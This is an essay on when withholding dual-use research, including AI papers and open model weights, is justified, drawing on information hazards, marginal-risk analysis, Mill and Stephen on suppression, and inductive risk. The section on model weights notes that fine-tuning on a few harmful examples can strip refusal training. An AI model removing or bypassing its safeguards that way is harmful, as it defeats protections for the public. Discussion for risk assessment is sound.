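# When restricting the publication of dual-use AI research is justified under uncertain danger

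## Dual-use research, forms of restriction, and what is uncertain

Dual-use research produces results that people can use directly both for protection or other benefit and for serious harm. Researchers must often decide whether to publish such results before anyone knows how dangerous they are. In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. The new strain's toxin had no known antidote. Publishing the strain's genetic sequence might have helped other laboratories find one, but it might also have helped a poisoner, so the team reported the discovery and withheld the sequence. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the US National Academies, reports that existing antitoxins were later found to block the strain. This does not show that the team chose wrongly, since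 they had to act on what they knew in 2013.

AI developers must decide whether to restrict access to their papers, to safety research that exposes weaknesses in AI systems, and to the systems themselves. Disputes about these decisions tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a restriction needs proof of danger, whether it would keep the result from people who would misuse it, and who has the right to decide. For example, someone can believe that weak evidence is enough to justify withholding a result and still think it pointless to withhold a particular one because a rival will publish it next month.

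### Dual-use results and information hazards

"Dual use" once meant research with both civilian and military applications, and nuclear physics was the standard example. Biology moved to the centre of the debate in 2001, when Australian researchers published their work on a mousepox strain that killed even vaccinated mice and someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. Almost any finding in the life sciences could be used for harm, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2005, defined a narrower class called "dual use research of concern". It covers work that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" is the main limit on this class. It excludes a better microscope, for example, which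 might one day help a poisoner but only after much further work.

AI fits the definition less neatly. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the same language model can correct grammar and write phishing emails. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that much AI research aims at very general capabilities, which makes it hard to tell at the outset which projects could do harm.

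In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines a broader term, "information hazard", as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms, three of which matter most for publication and can be illustrated with a school exam. The answer sheet is a data hazard because it contains specific details that a cheat can use directly. The remark that the teacher reuses old questions is an idea hazard. It contains no answers, but a pupil who hears it can look for them in the old papers in the library. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. If everyone knows about the old papers and the teacher warns the class to keep away from the one for 2019, a pupil who would never have read through twenty papers now has only one to read.

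The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of hazard may do nothing for another. Leaving out details protects against a data hazard, but a capable reader may need only the news that something works. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction. Conspicuous secrecy can also create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, in Bostrom's view a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. His typology can help a team see what kind of danger it may be facing, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

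### Forms of restriction and who can impose them

A restriction is any step, voluntary or imposed, that keeps a result or model from full public release. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They also observe that ordinary practice is already not fully open. Few AI researchers always publish systems that others can run, or everything needed for a straightforward replication, and their reasons are often practical or commercial. The table lists restrictions from mild to strong, but the order is only approximate, since a five-year delay may hold a field back more than the omission of one paragraph of methods.

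| Form | What the public gets | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything, later | Author, laboratory or journal |
| Redaction | The finding, without the details needed to repeat it, and a statement that they are missing | Author, laboratory or journal |
| Circulation to vetted readers | A summary or nothing, while approved readers get the whole | Author, laboratory, or a state that controls the data |
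| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first, the rest as evidence comes in | Laboratory |
| Controlled access | Use of a model through its developer, who can monitor, refuse or withdraw it | Laboratory |
| Classification | Nothing | State |

Delay makes the most sense when defenders can use the time. Computer security researchers commonly withhold news of a flaw while the software's maker repairs it. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which chosen defenders have some knowledge or capability before the public does. Governments can also ask for a delay. In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had already accepted a mathematical model of a botulinum attack on the milk supply when a senior US health official wrote to the journal. The journal held the paper back while its representatives met with government representatives. The Academy's council then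 published the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

The California team redacted its own paper. Journals can demand that authors do the same. In a 2003 joint statement in *Science*, the editors of major life-science journals said that if a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit, the author should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They also promised to print enough detail for others to reproduce an experiment, which redaction removes. As of 2017, the National Academies had found no agreed guidelines for choosing between these commitments. Journals seldom use their power to demand changes or refuse papers. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, told the Academies' committee that it rejected no manuscripts solely on dual-use grounds. The best-known attempt at redaction, over two papers on H5N1 bird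 flu, began with advice from the government's biosecurity board.

Sharing research only with vetted readers requires someone to vet them. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in *Science* that governments limit public access to a narrow set of new pathogen data, so that nobody can train AI models on it unobserved (Newsmax, *Scientists*, 2026). Legitimate researchers would keep their access, under rules like those for sensitive health records. Any such scheme is weakened when readers pass material on. Solaiman notes that an organisation cannot fully monitor whether approved users share credentials or files, though she still considers restricted access a barrier.

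Staged release and controlled access are used mainly in AI, where what is withheld is a working system. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Some writers also use "staged release" for opening a single model to progressively larger groups. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Vetted security partners tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 first, then a wider public got access through its developer, Z.AI, and the model was published in full once the safety evaluations were complete. Tse's co-authors include Z.AI staff, so this is an insider's account. Under controlled access, the model is never published in full. It stays on the developer's machines, and users send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model.

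Only the state can classify research, and in the United States it has no direct power over a manuscript beyond classification. NSDD-189, a Reagan-era directive, makes open release the rule for unclassified research, subject to existing law. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, concluded from this in 2005 that officials can advise and editors should listen, but officials cannot order a journal to drop a paper because they find it "sensitive".

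A state can still attach conditions to its research funding. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The policy also allows grants to carry conditions on how researchers handle information. It leaves stricter manuscript review to journals, which "could consider" it. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A biological AI model built at an American university can therefore be exempt even if the ban covers the laboratory experiment it might inform.

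By the time a journal sees a manuscript, much of its content may have spread through conference talks, drafts and conversations with colleagues. A National Research Council committee made this point in 2004, when it recommended review at the earliest stages of a project. Authors and laboratories, unlike journals, can act at that stage.

### How publishing model weights differs from publishing a paper

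An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly using large amounts of data. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Most such models are not "open source" in the strict sense, because the developer withholds the training data and code.

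Releasing a model's weights provides its capability more directly than publishing a paper about the method. A reader of the paper must still find the data, computers and skill to rebuild the model, and each of these requirements stops some people. Someone who downloads the weights skips the training and its cost, and needs only hardware large enough to run the model. Solaiman accordingly separates the model from the components that help others replicate it, such as a technical paper, training code and configuration settings. A laboratory can release either without the other, so publishing the paper and releasing the weights are separate decisions.

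Publication also ends the developer's control. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that access broadens, users can customise the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer monitor use or take the model back. Users can customise a model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of further training, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The largest models need costly hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues infer that well-resourced actors pose most of the danger at first, but add that one such group can remove the safeguards and republish the altered version for everyone else.

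Model weights cannot be redacted as a paper can, because nobody can identify and black out the dangerous parts of billions of numbers. The closest alternative is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, but note that a user can still supply the missing information when running the model.

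### Risk, uncertainty and the four unknowns

Risk, in the strict sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as a dice player does. Uncertainty means that they know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The National Academies draw this distinction and apply it to the decision whether to publish a paper without redaction. Everyone can name the outcome to avoid, such as an attack that uses the published method, but nobody knows its probability. Kapoor and colleagues mention a worse position, "unknown unknowns", in which even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Writers on AI often use "risk" loosely for all three conditions, including in set phrases such as "marginal risk".

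Four things are usually unknown when a team has to choose.

The harm that misuse could cause depends on the most a capable person could do with the result and on the defences an attack would meet. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want developers to try training the safeguards away before release, because tests of the unmodified model give only a lower bound on what it can do. Defences can be as hard to assess as attacks. The botulinum strain seemed more dangerous before anyone knew that existing antitoxins worked on it.

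The likelihood of misuse is separate from the severity of the harm, since a method for causing great harm may attract nobody. Whittlestone and Ovadya say this likelihood depends on whether malicious people notice the capability, what skills and resources they need to use it, and whether they gain enough from it to continue. Researchers can measure part of this as uplift, which is how much a model or document improves someone's performance at a harmful task, but an uplift trial can't be used to estimate how many people would want to attempt the task.

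It is also unclear whether a substitute will appear, meaning another route to the same capability, such as rediscovery, theft or a rival's release. If a substitute is readily available, restriction achieves little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. It records no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

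Finally, the benefits of openness are hard to predict. Outsiders may find flaws that the developer missed, defenders may build tools, and speakers of small languages may get a model that no company would have made for them. Some research on how models work internally needs only the weights, while studying how bias passes from data into a model also requires the training data. The harms of restriction are just as hard to predict. It can concentrate power in the few laboratories that hold the results, and it can discourage legitimate work because researchers cannot tell whether that work will be restricted.

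### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people could already do without it. A language model that repeats facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia may look alarming but add almost no danger. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing danger, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be correct, but cannot by itself show that open models increase the danger.

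The procedure does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They based both judgements on the models of early 2024 and expected such findings to change as models and defences changed.

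An estimate of the danger that a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, which may be the internet without any AI model, the open models already in circulation, or the same model under controlled access. Using the last baseline can lead people to overestimate the danger added by opening the weights, because they may assume the controlled version is safe even if users can easily get round its safeguards.

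Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added danger against the added benefit. Judging each release by its added danger can also miss a large total increase, because each new model is compared with a baseline that already includes the previous one. If each of ten successive releases raised the danger by 5 per cent, the total increase would be 63 per cent, though no single release would look alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

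## The argument that suppression asserts no falsehood

A general objection to withholding research that might be dangerous is that anyone can be wrong, so nobody is entitled to decide what others may hear. John Stuart Mill made the best-known version of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859). His critic James Fitzjames Stephen answered that someone can suppress a statement without claiming it is false. This answer suits dual-use research, where a result is usually dangerous only if it is correct.

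### Mill's argument from fallibility

Mill's argument, in the book's second chapter, is aimed at people who want to silence an opinion because they are sure it is false. It has three steps:

1. Someone who silences an opinion as false treats their own certainty as absolute certainty, and so assumes that they are infallible.
2. No person, government or age is infallible.
3. Therefore nobody is justified in silencing an opinion as false.

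Few people would deny the second step. Mill observes that every age has held opinions that later ages thought absurd, and that someone who is a Churchman in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian if born in Peking. The first step is harder to accept, because people act on fallible beliefs all the time. Mill himself points out that governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. It is not obvious why the chance of error should stop them from suppressing an opinion they think harmful.

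Mill answers that suppression removes the means of finding the error. People may rely on a belief that nobody has refuted when everyone has had the chance, but they may not assume it is true in order to prevent its refutation. Mill does not object to confidence itself. By an assumption of infallibility he means "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side.

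The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter reproduced by The Victorian Web, distinguishes two arguments here that readers often merge. The "Avoidance of Mistake" argument warns that a censor may suppress something true. The "Assumption of Infallibility" argument holds that nobody has rational grounds for a belief that others may not contest, even if the belief is true, so it also applies to a censor who happens to be right.

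Hrishikesh Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a person's knowledge entitles them to do. If you know that you are meeting a friend at a certain restaurant, you are justified in driving there but not in switching off your phone, since your friend may message you that the plan has changed. Joshi compares censorship to switching off the phone. A censor may know that a claim is true and still have no right to block future evidence against it. Joshi also adopts a reading of Mill on which censors need not believe themselves infallible, but only an infallible person could be justified in censoring.

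### Stephen's reply

Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, published his answer as a book, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, in 1873 (*Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty*). He valued liberty for its effects on society and wanted to weigh its advantages and disadvantages case by case. In a passage that Joshi quotes from the second edition, Stephen writes that an opinion "may be suppressed because it is true", or because its truth is doubtful and discussing it seems undesirable. He says that people who suppress an opinion for these reasons do not assume they are infallible.

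On this reply, Mill's argument still applies to heresies and other opinions that censors call false, but not to everything that people suppress. The California team withheld the botulinum sequence because they thought it was correct. A wrong sequence would have been useless to a poisoner, so they would have had little reason to hide it. They did not have to be certain, because a sequence that is probably right is already a reason for concern.

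The reply has a drawback, however. Christopher Macleod's *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* (2021) explains that Mill defends free discussion separately for true, false and partly true opinions. When someone suppresses a true opinion, other people lose the chance to exchange error for truth. A laboratory that withholds a result because it is correct admits that it is causing this loss. It therefore has to argue that the harm it prevents is worse than the loss of the knowledge, and cannot excuse itself by saying that the result was probably worthless.

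Macleod thinks that Mill leaves room for that argument. On his reading, the second chapter is only about what free discussion does for knowledge, so it cannot show that discussion should be free whatever else is at stake. Experiments on human beings might also produce knowledge, but that would not mean they should be permitted. Macleod says that when knowledge conflicts with another valuable end, such as security, Mill's wider philosophy requires judging which contributes more to human happiness. He finds one such judgement in Mill's writing on libel. Mill would not have let the press accuse people of discreditable private acts even where the accusations were true, and his reason was not that they might be mistaken.

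Scholars disagree about how far such exceptions go. Joshi cites Daniel Jacobson, who reads Mill as an absolutist about free speech, and David Brink, whose reading is more qualified. Macleod takes "discussion" in the chapter to mean stating and considering claims that can be true or false. Stating that a method works is discussion in this sense, but releasing a file of model weights is not, because the file contains no claim. The chapter would therefore not protect the release, although Macleod expects that other parts of the book could support a limited defence of expression more broadly.

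Mill and Joshi are mainly concerned with censors who stop other people from speaking, whereas an author who leaves a paragraph out of her own paper stops nobody else from finding and publishing the same thing. If no one else has the result, though, she has still decided for everyone that they will not hear it. A journal or government that makes her remove the paragraph comes much closer to Mill's censor.

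### Whether others can challenge the claim of danger

Some of Mill's contemporaries wanted to protect certain beliefs from criticism because society needed them, whether or not they were true. Mill replied that this defence of suppression still assumes infallibility, but about a belief's usefulness, which is "itself matter of opinion" and needs discussion as much as its truth does. The same objection applies to judgments of danger. A laboratory can withhold a method without saying anything false about whether it works, but it still claims that releasing the method would do more harm than good. That claim may be wrong, and the evidence against it may be in what the laboratory withheld.

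Ten responds to this problem by imagining two statements. One says that the members of some race are stupid, and the other says that publishing such remarks during a period of racial tension will cause riots. A government can suppress the first while leaving everyone free to dispute the second, which is the claim of danger. Mill would object that the truth of an opinion is part of its usefulness, so people cannot discuss one without the other. Ten thinks this goes too far, because the insult could start a riot whether or not it was true.

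Ten's solution works less well for research, because the danger of a finding usually depends on whether it is true. A method for making a toxin is a threat mainly if it works, so anyone who wants to test the claim of danger may first have to test the method. People who have not seen the method can still debate some questions, such as how many laboratories have the necessary equipment or whether another team is close to the same discovery. For the other questions, someone outside the original team needs access, but the whole public does not. For example, a laboratory needs a sample of a new toxin, or the means to make one, to find out whether an existing antitoxin blocks it, but a journal does not have to publish the sequence.

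Joshi argues that a claim of harm needs continual testing because circumstances change. A belief that helps a society in wartime may do nothing for it in peace. He adds that even a censor who starts with excellent evidence will gradually lose it. The censor cannot tell what people have since discovered and kept to themselves, and researchers have less reason to look for evidence they cannot publish. In his example, if censors had protected Newton's physics from criticism in 1859, people today would have weaker grounds for believing it than people had then. A laboratory that withheld a method five years ago because no defence existed is in a comparable position. Someone may have developed a defence since, or the secrecy may have kept anyone from trying.

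Hiding evidence can also lead other people into mistakes. Joshi gives the example of a murder investigation in which Plum conceals compelling evidence against Mustard, and the court convicts Scarlett. The court reasons well from what it knows, and Plum bears the blame. If a laboratory conceals a weakness in a water filter and a city buys the filter relying on the published tests, the laboratory is partly responsible for the purchase. It may still have been right to conceal the weakness, but this harm counts against doing so.

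Concealment by several people can also add up. Joshi imagines several people who each hold a small piece of evidence against a belief. A censor who allows only decisive evidence will silence all of them, even if their combined evidence would be decisive. The same could happen when laboratories separately test a supposedly dangerous method. If each finds one minor obstacle to using it and keeps quiet because the subject is sensitive, nobody learns that the obstacles together make the method impractical.

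Joshi still accepts some restrictions. He thinks people should suppress a trivial truth about yesterday's weather if a demon would otherwise destroy the world. He considers censorship easier to justify when its effects are local and the information has little significance for anyone else. Omitting a single sequence has more local effects than a rule against publishing on a whole class of organisms. But dual-use findings tend to matter to other people, since the detail an attacker needs is often important to defenders too.

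### Acting on a probability

A team can answer that it claims no certainty about the danger either. It might put the chance of serious harm at 10 per cent and consider that enough, without claiming to be infallible. People often take precautions on this basis, and Joshi himself mentions that they buy health insurance because they don't know that they will stay well.

This is a good answer to the charge of overconfidence, but it does not address Mill's worry about correction, which applies to an estimate of 10 per cent as much as to a claim of certainty. Suppose the team puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, the harm would amount to 1,000 units on some scale, and publication would bring 20 units of benefit. The expected harm is 100 units, so the team withholds the paper. An outside chemist knows that one of the ingredients is almost impossible to obtain, which lowers the chance to 1 per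 cent and the expected harm to 10 units, so the team should publish. But if it shows nobody the list of ingredients, it will keep acting on the wrong estimate, however modestly it states it. The correction could also raise the estimate, if the chemist knew of a cheap replacement for an ingredient the team thought rare.

The team can therefore act on a probability while admitting that it may be wrong, provided that someone is able to show the error. It can state its reasons, let an informed outsider challenge them, and set a date to review the decision. How high the probability must be to justify a restriction is a separate question.

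Publishing is also a fallible decision that affects other people, including the possible victims of an attack. Mill's argument supports publication because open discussion brings errors to light. This is a strong reason to publish a mistaken theory, which loses its influence as critics expose it, but criticism does not stop a method of causing harm from working.

Mill accepted some limits on speech that is about to cause violence. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not deliver it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, whom Ten quotes, asked whether the same principle would have required society to suppress the scientific papers that made the atom bomb possible. Ten suggests that a follower of Mill could avoid this conclusion by allowing restrictions only when the harm is immediate.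 He argues that long-range predictions are unreliable, that other people's later choices contribute to the harm, and that critics can meanwhile argue against the dangerous opinion. He also fears what a state would do with a general power to prevent long-term damage, since most new and unpopular ideas look dangerous to the majority.

These considerations apply only in part to weapons research. It is hard to predict what others will do with a paper many years later, but the time between publication and attack helps only if defenders can use it to prepare, because argument does not protect anyone from a bomb. Ten also gives a reason for doubting long-term harms, but he limits its scope. What counts as theft depends on a society's property laws, which may change before the predicted theft happens. Physical injury is a harm under any laws, so a long delay gives no reason to doubt that a future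 poisoning would be one. Anyone who adopts a strict rule of immediacy therefore has to accept that it would protect papers whose likely harm is delayed and very large.

### Withholding and deceiving

Stephen's reply can also suggest a defence against the charge of dishonesty. Lying means stating something one believes false in order to make someone else believe it, so someone who publishes nothing has not lied. But people can mislead others without saying anything false, and some ways of withholding research do this.

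Suppose a laboratory discovers a treatment that lets a certain toxin survive the heating that normally makes milk safe. The laboratory wants to keep the treatment from poisoners and can do so in three ways.

If a laboratory discovers that heating does not destroy a toxin in milk and says nothing, dairies will go on believing that heating makes the milk safe. If the laboratory has never published on the subject, it did not create this false belief, though it has passed up the chance to correct it. But if it announced last year that heating makes milk safe, its silence misleads readers, who reasonably expect scientists to correct a published claim when they learn that it is wrong.

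The paper can be published with a marked redaction. It reports that some treatment protects the toxin from heat, and says that the authors left out what the treatment is because of the danger. Dairies learn that heating may not be enough, and other researchers know what is missing and can ask for it. But a poisoner also learns that such a treatment exists, which is the idea hazard that Bostrom describes.

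Another option is to publish a falsified method, with one step changed so that anyone who follows it will fail. This is a lie, and it harms honest researchers. A laboratory developing a defence may spend months on a procedure that cannot work, then report that the original effect was not real. If readers discover the change, they will have reason to doubt everything else the authors have published. The false step's one advantage over a marked gap is that a poisoner does not know anything is missing, but this requires deceiving every other reader as well.

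Selective publication can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Suppose laboratories test 20 treatments, and heating still destroys the toxin in 16 cases but fails in 4. If they publish only the 16 reassuring results, a reader of the literature will find that heating worked every time, when it failed in one case out of five. Once readers know that laboratories withhold alarming results, they can no longer be reassured by a lack of bad news, even on subjects where there is none to hide. Joshi argues more generally that people who may be seeing a biased part of the evidence have a reason to doubt what it seems to support.

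Silence conveys different things depending on what the audience expects. The personal blog mittmattmutt describes how a philosopher named Swanson explains why bystanders fail to step in when someone behaves abusively. Each person's silence may suggest to the others that the abuser is dangerous, or that the case is less clear than it looks, which makes them less likely to speak. Swanson's subject is social pressure, and the blog offers no measurements, but something similar could happen among laboratories. If several notice a weakness and none reports it, each may take the others' silence as a sign that there is nothing to report. A laboratory can reduce the problem by announcing in advance that it withholds certain kinds of results, so that readers know not to treat its silence as reassurance.

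A false reason for withholding is a lie even when the withholding is justified. If a company keeps a method secret to protect its sales but says the method is too dangerous to publish, it misleads the public about the danger, and people take later warnings less seriously. A laboratory that fears drawing attention to a hazard may be tempted to say it cut the details for lack of space, but it doesn't need to lie because it can decline to give a reason.

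### Checking a result that stays undisclosed

Authors who mark a redaction ask readers to believe that the missing part exists, works and is as dangerous as claimed. Other people can check some of this without the missing part being made public.

The simplest way to expose a withheld result to criticism is to show it in full to vetted reviewers. They can try to repeat the work, then state publicly whether they succeeded and whether they agree about the danger. They can also judge whether the authors could safely have published more. This meets some of Mill's demand that people expose their judgements to criticism, though he wanted "a standing invitation to the whole world" and a panel has only a few members. The panel may also share the authors' assumptions, especially if the authors chose it. Mill notes that the Catholic Church heard a "devil's advocate" against each candidate before it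 declared anyone a saint, and a panel could likewise ask one member to argue for publication. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which limits how many critics can examine a dangerous result.

A cryptographic commitment lets authors prove later what they had written by an earlier date. They add a long string of random characters to the complete manuscript and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). They publish the code and keep the file private. Nobody can feasibly recover the manuscript from the code or construct a different manuscript with the same code. When the authors eventually release the file and the random characters, anyone can run the function again and check whether the codes match. Without the random characters, a reader who suspected that the secret was one of a thousand possible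 values could compute the code for each and look for a match.

Scientists used a cruder form of this long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters of his law of springs in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they spelled. This let him show that he had the idea first without giving it to his rivals. A modern commitment can do the same for researchers who would otherwise rush to publish a hazardous result for fear of losing the credit.

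Authors can also commit to their estimate of the danger and their reasons for it, so that they cannot quietly rewrite these later. But a commitment proves only that a file existed and has not changed, not that its contents are correct. An author could even commit to several contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true, unless a public register lists every commitment and authors must open them all.

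A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. In a standard example, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. She holds them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. You can answer correctly every time because you can see the colours. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

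More elaborate mathematics extends the same idea to statements about computer programs. A researcher could prove that she knows an input that makes a certain program fail, without revealing the input. In principle, a company could prove that a model it has committed to reached a given score on a given test, though this may take a great deal of computation for a large model. The method works only for statements that a computer can check, so it cannot establish that a bacterium behaves as a paper describes, which takes an experiment, or that publication would be harmful. It also does not remove any idea hazard.

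These methods can support one another. If reviewers confirm that the file they examined matches a published commitment, the authors cannot later claim that the panel approved a different version. But the reviewers' judgement of the danger is still a human opinion about what other people will do, and no cryptographic method can replace it.

### How far the reply reaches

Stephen's reply can be used to defend bad restrictions as well as good ones. Joshi imagines a dictator who hides evidence that people in other countries live better, because he fears that he would lose power if it spread. The dictator suppresses the evidence because it is true, so he can use Stephen's reply as readily as the California team could. The dictator and the team differ in the harm they want to prevent and in their right to decide, and the reply addresses neither difference. It also does not answer the objections,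 developed by T. M. Scanlon among others, that rest on the proper relationship between citizens and the state. Someone who withholds research can use the reply to rebut the charge of claiming infallibility about the content, but needs other reasons to justify withholding it.

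## Who may restrict research, and how strong the evidence must be

A team that admits it may be wrong about a danger still has to decide how likely the harm must be before it withholds a result. Under the simplest test, the team should restrict a result when the expected harm of releasing it, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is greater than the benefit. If *B* is the benefit, *H* the harm and *p* the probability of the harm, the team should restrict when *p* > *B*/*H*. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1,000, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough, so the test can favour restriction even when misuse is very unlikely.

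In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (edited by Brian Rappert and Michael Selgelid, 2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist considering a project that may show how to make a flu virus spread between people through the air. He supposes a 50 per cent chance that the project leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people. In expectation, the project would save 2,500 lives and cause 5,000 deaths, so the scientist should not go ahead, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. Expected deaths would equal expected lives saved if the chance of an attack were 2.5 per cent. The decision could therefore depend on whether that chance is 2 or 3 per cent, which few people could say with confidence.

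This example assumes that the scientist has only two options and that nobody else would make the discovery. She could also redact or delay the paper, and her estimate of each option's expected value would have to include the chance that someone else publishes first. The example also measures value only in lives, and there may be no common scale for lives, privacy and knowledge. Thomas Douglas therefore treats the calculation as an imperfect guide. A team may prefer an option with a lower expected value if its outcomes are less uncertain, or if it has merits that the scale leaves out. He also suggests that scientists could save effort by following a simple rule, such as going ahead unless there is a clear and present risk of misuse, and leave hard cases to a committee of scientific, health and security experts.

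### The cost of each kind of error

The expected-value test requires less evidence of danger when the possible harm is greater. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence needed to accept any scientific hypothesis similarly depends on how serious a mistake would be. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

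The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates it with experiments that test whether a chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without the chemical, so researchers must choose how large a difference between the dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. Requiring a larger difference reduces false positives, in which a harmless chemical appears harmful, but produces more false negatives, in which a harmful chemical appears safe. Researchers can reduce both errors at once only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

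A false positive means withholding a harmless paper, and a false negative means publishing a dangerous one. If a false negative does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, it makes sense to accept many false positives. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the harm. A rule that withholds all of them will, on average, suppress 999 harmless papers to stop one dangerous one. Under the expected-value test, the benefit of stopping that paper roughly equals the loss of the other 999, but researchers would notice that 1,000 papers were missing and might never learn which one was dangerous.

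Some philosophers object that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Ernan McMullin thought that the practical consequences of error were a matter for the people who apply science. Heather Douglas answers that people act on what scientists affirm, and that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and classify data, which the public never sees. The objection is weaker for decisions about publication, because publishing is an action as well as a report of belief. Even someone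 who thinks that values have no place in judging evidence can agree that the stakes matter when deciding whether to release it.

On Heather Douglas's account, values have only an indirect role, in which they help determine how much evidence is enough but do not count as evidence themselves. If misuse of a method would be catastrophic, a team has reason to act at a lower probability of misuse, but the severity of the harm does not make misuse more likely. A team that calls a method "probably dangerous" because the harm would be terrible is treating severity as evidence of likelihood.

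### Enormous but improbable harms

The expected-value test is flawed because anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can use it to restrict almost any paper. If the imagined harm is a billion times the benefit, a probability just above one in a billion is enough to justify restriction, and nobody can reliably distinguish such a probability from zero. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that repressive governments routinely defend censorship by claiming that the speech they suppress is dangerous.

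One reply is to ignore harms that are not plausible enough. Evans and colleagues defend restriction only where a catastrophe has a "non-negligible likelihood". In another chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Steve Clarke explains that such a threshold is hard to set because a high one excludes many of the dangers people wanted to guard against, while a low one excludes almost nothing. A numerical threshold can also miss risks that accumulate. If a journal ignores any risk of disaster below one in 1,000 and publishes 1,000 papers that each carry a risk of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is almost 10 per cent.

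The threshold could instead concern the kind of evidence. A team that wants to restrict a paper would have to say who might misuse it, what steps they would need to take, and which of those steps the paper makes easier. This would prevent restrictions based on disasters with no known route from the paper to the harm, and let outsiders dispute specific claims. But it would also prevent restrictions when the danger is real and nobody has worked out the route yet.

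Another reply is to treat speculative benefits in the same way as speculative harms. Suppose a critic says that a paper has a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of 100 lives. The author may answer that it has the same chance of helping to prevent such a pandemic, so the two claims cancel out. This reply stops people from counting remote harms while ignoring equally remote benefits, but it does not show which are larger. Both probabilities are guesses, and the decision depends on the difference between them. The paper should be published if its chance of preventing the pandemic is really twice its chance of causing one, but not if it is half.

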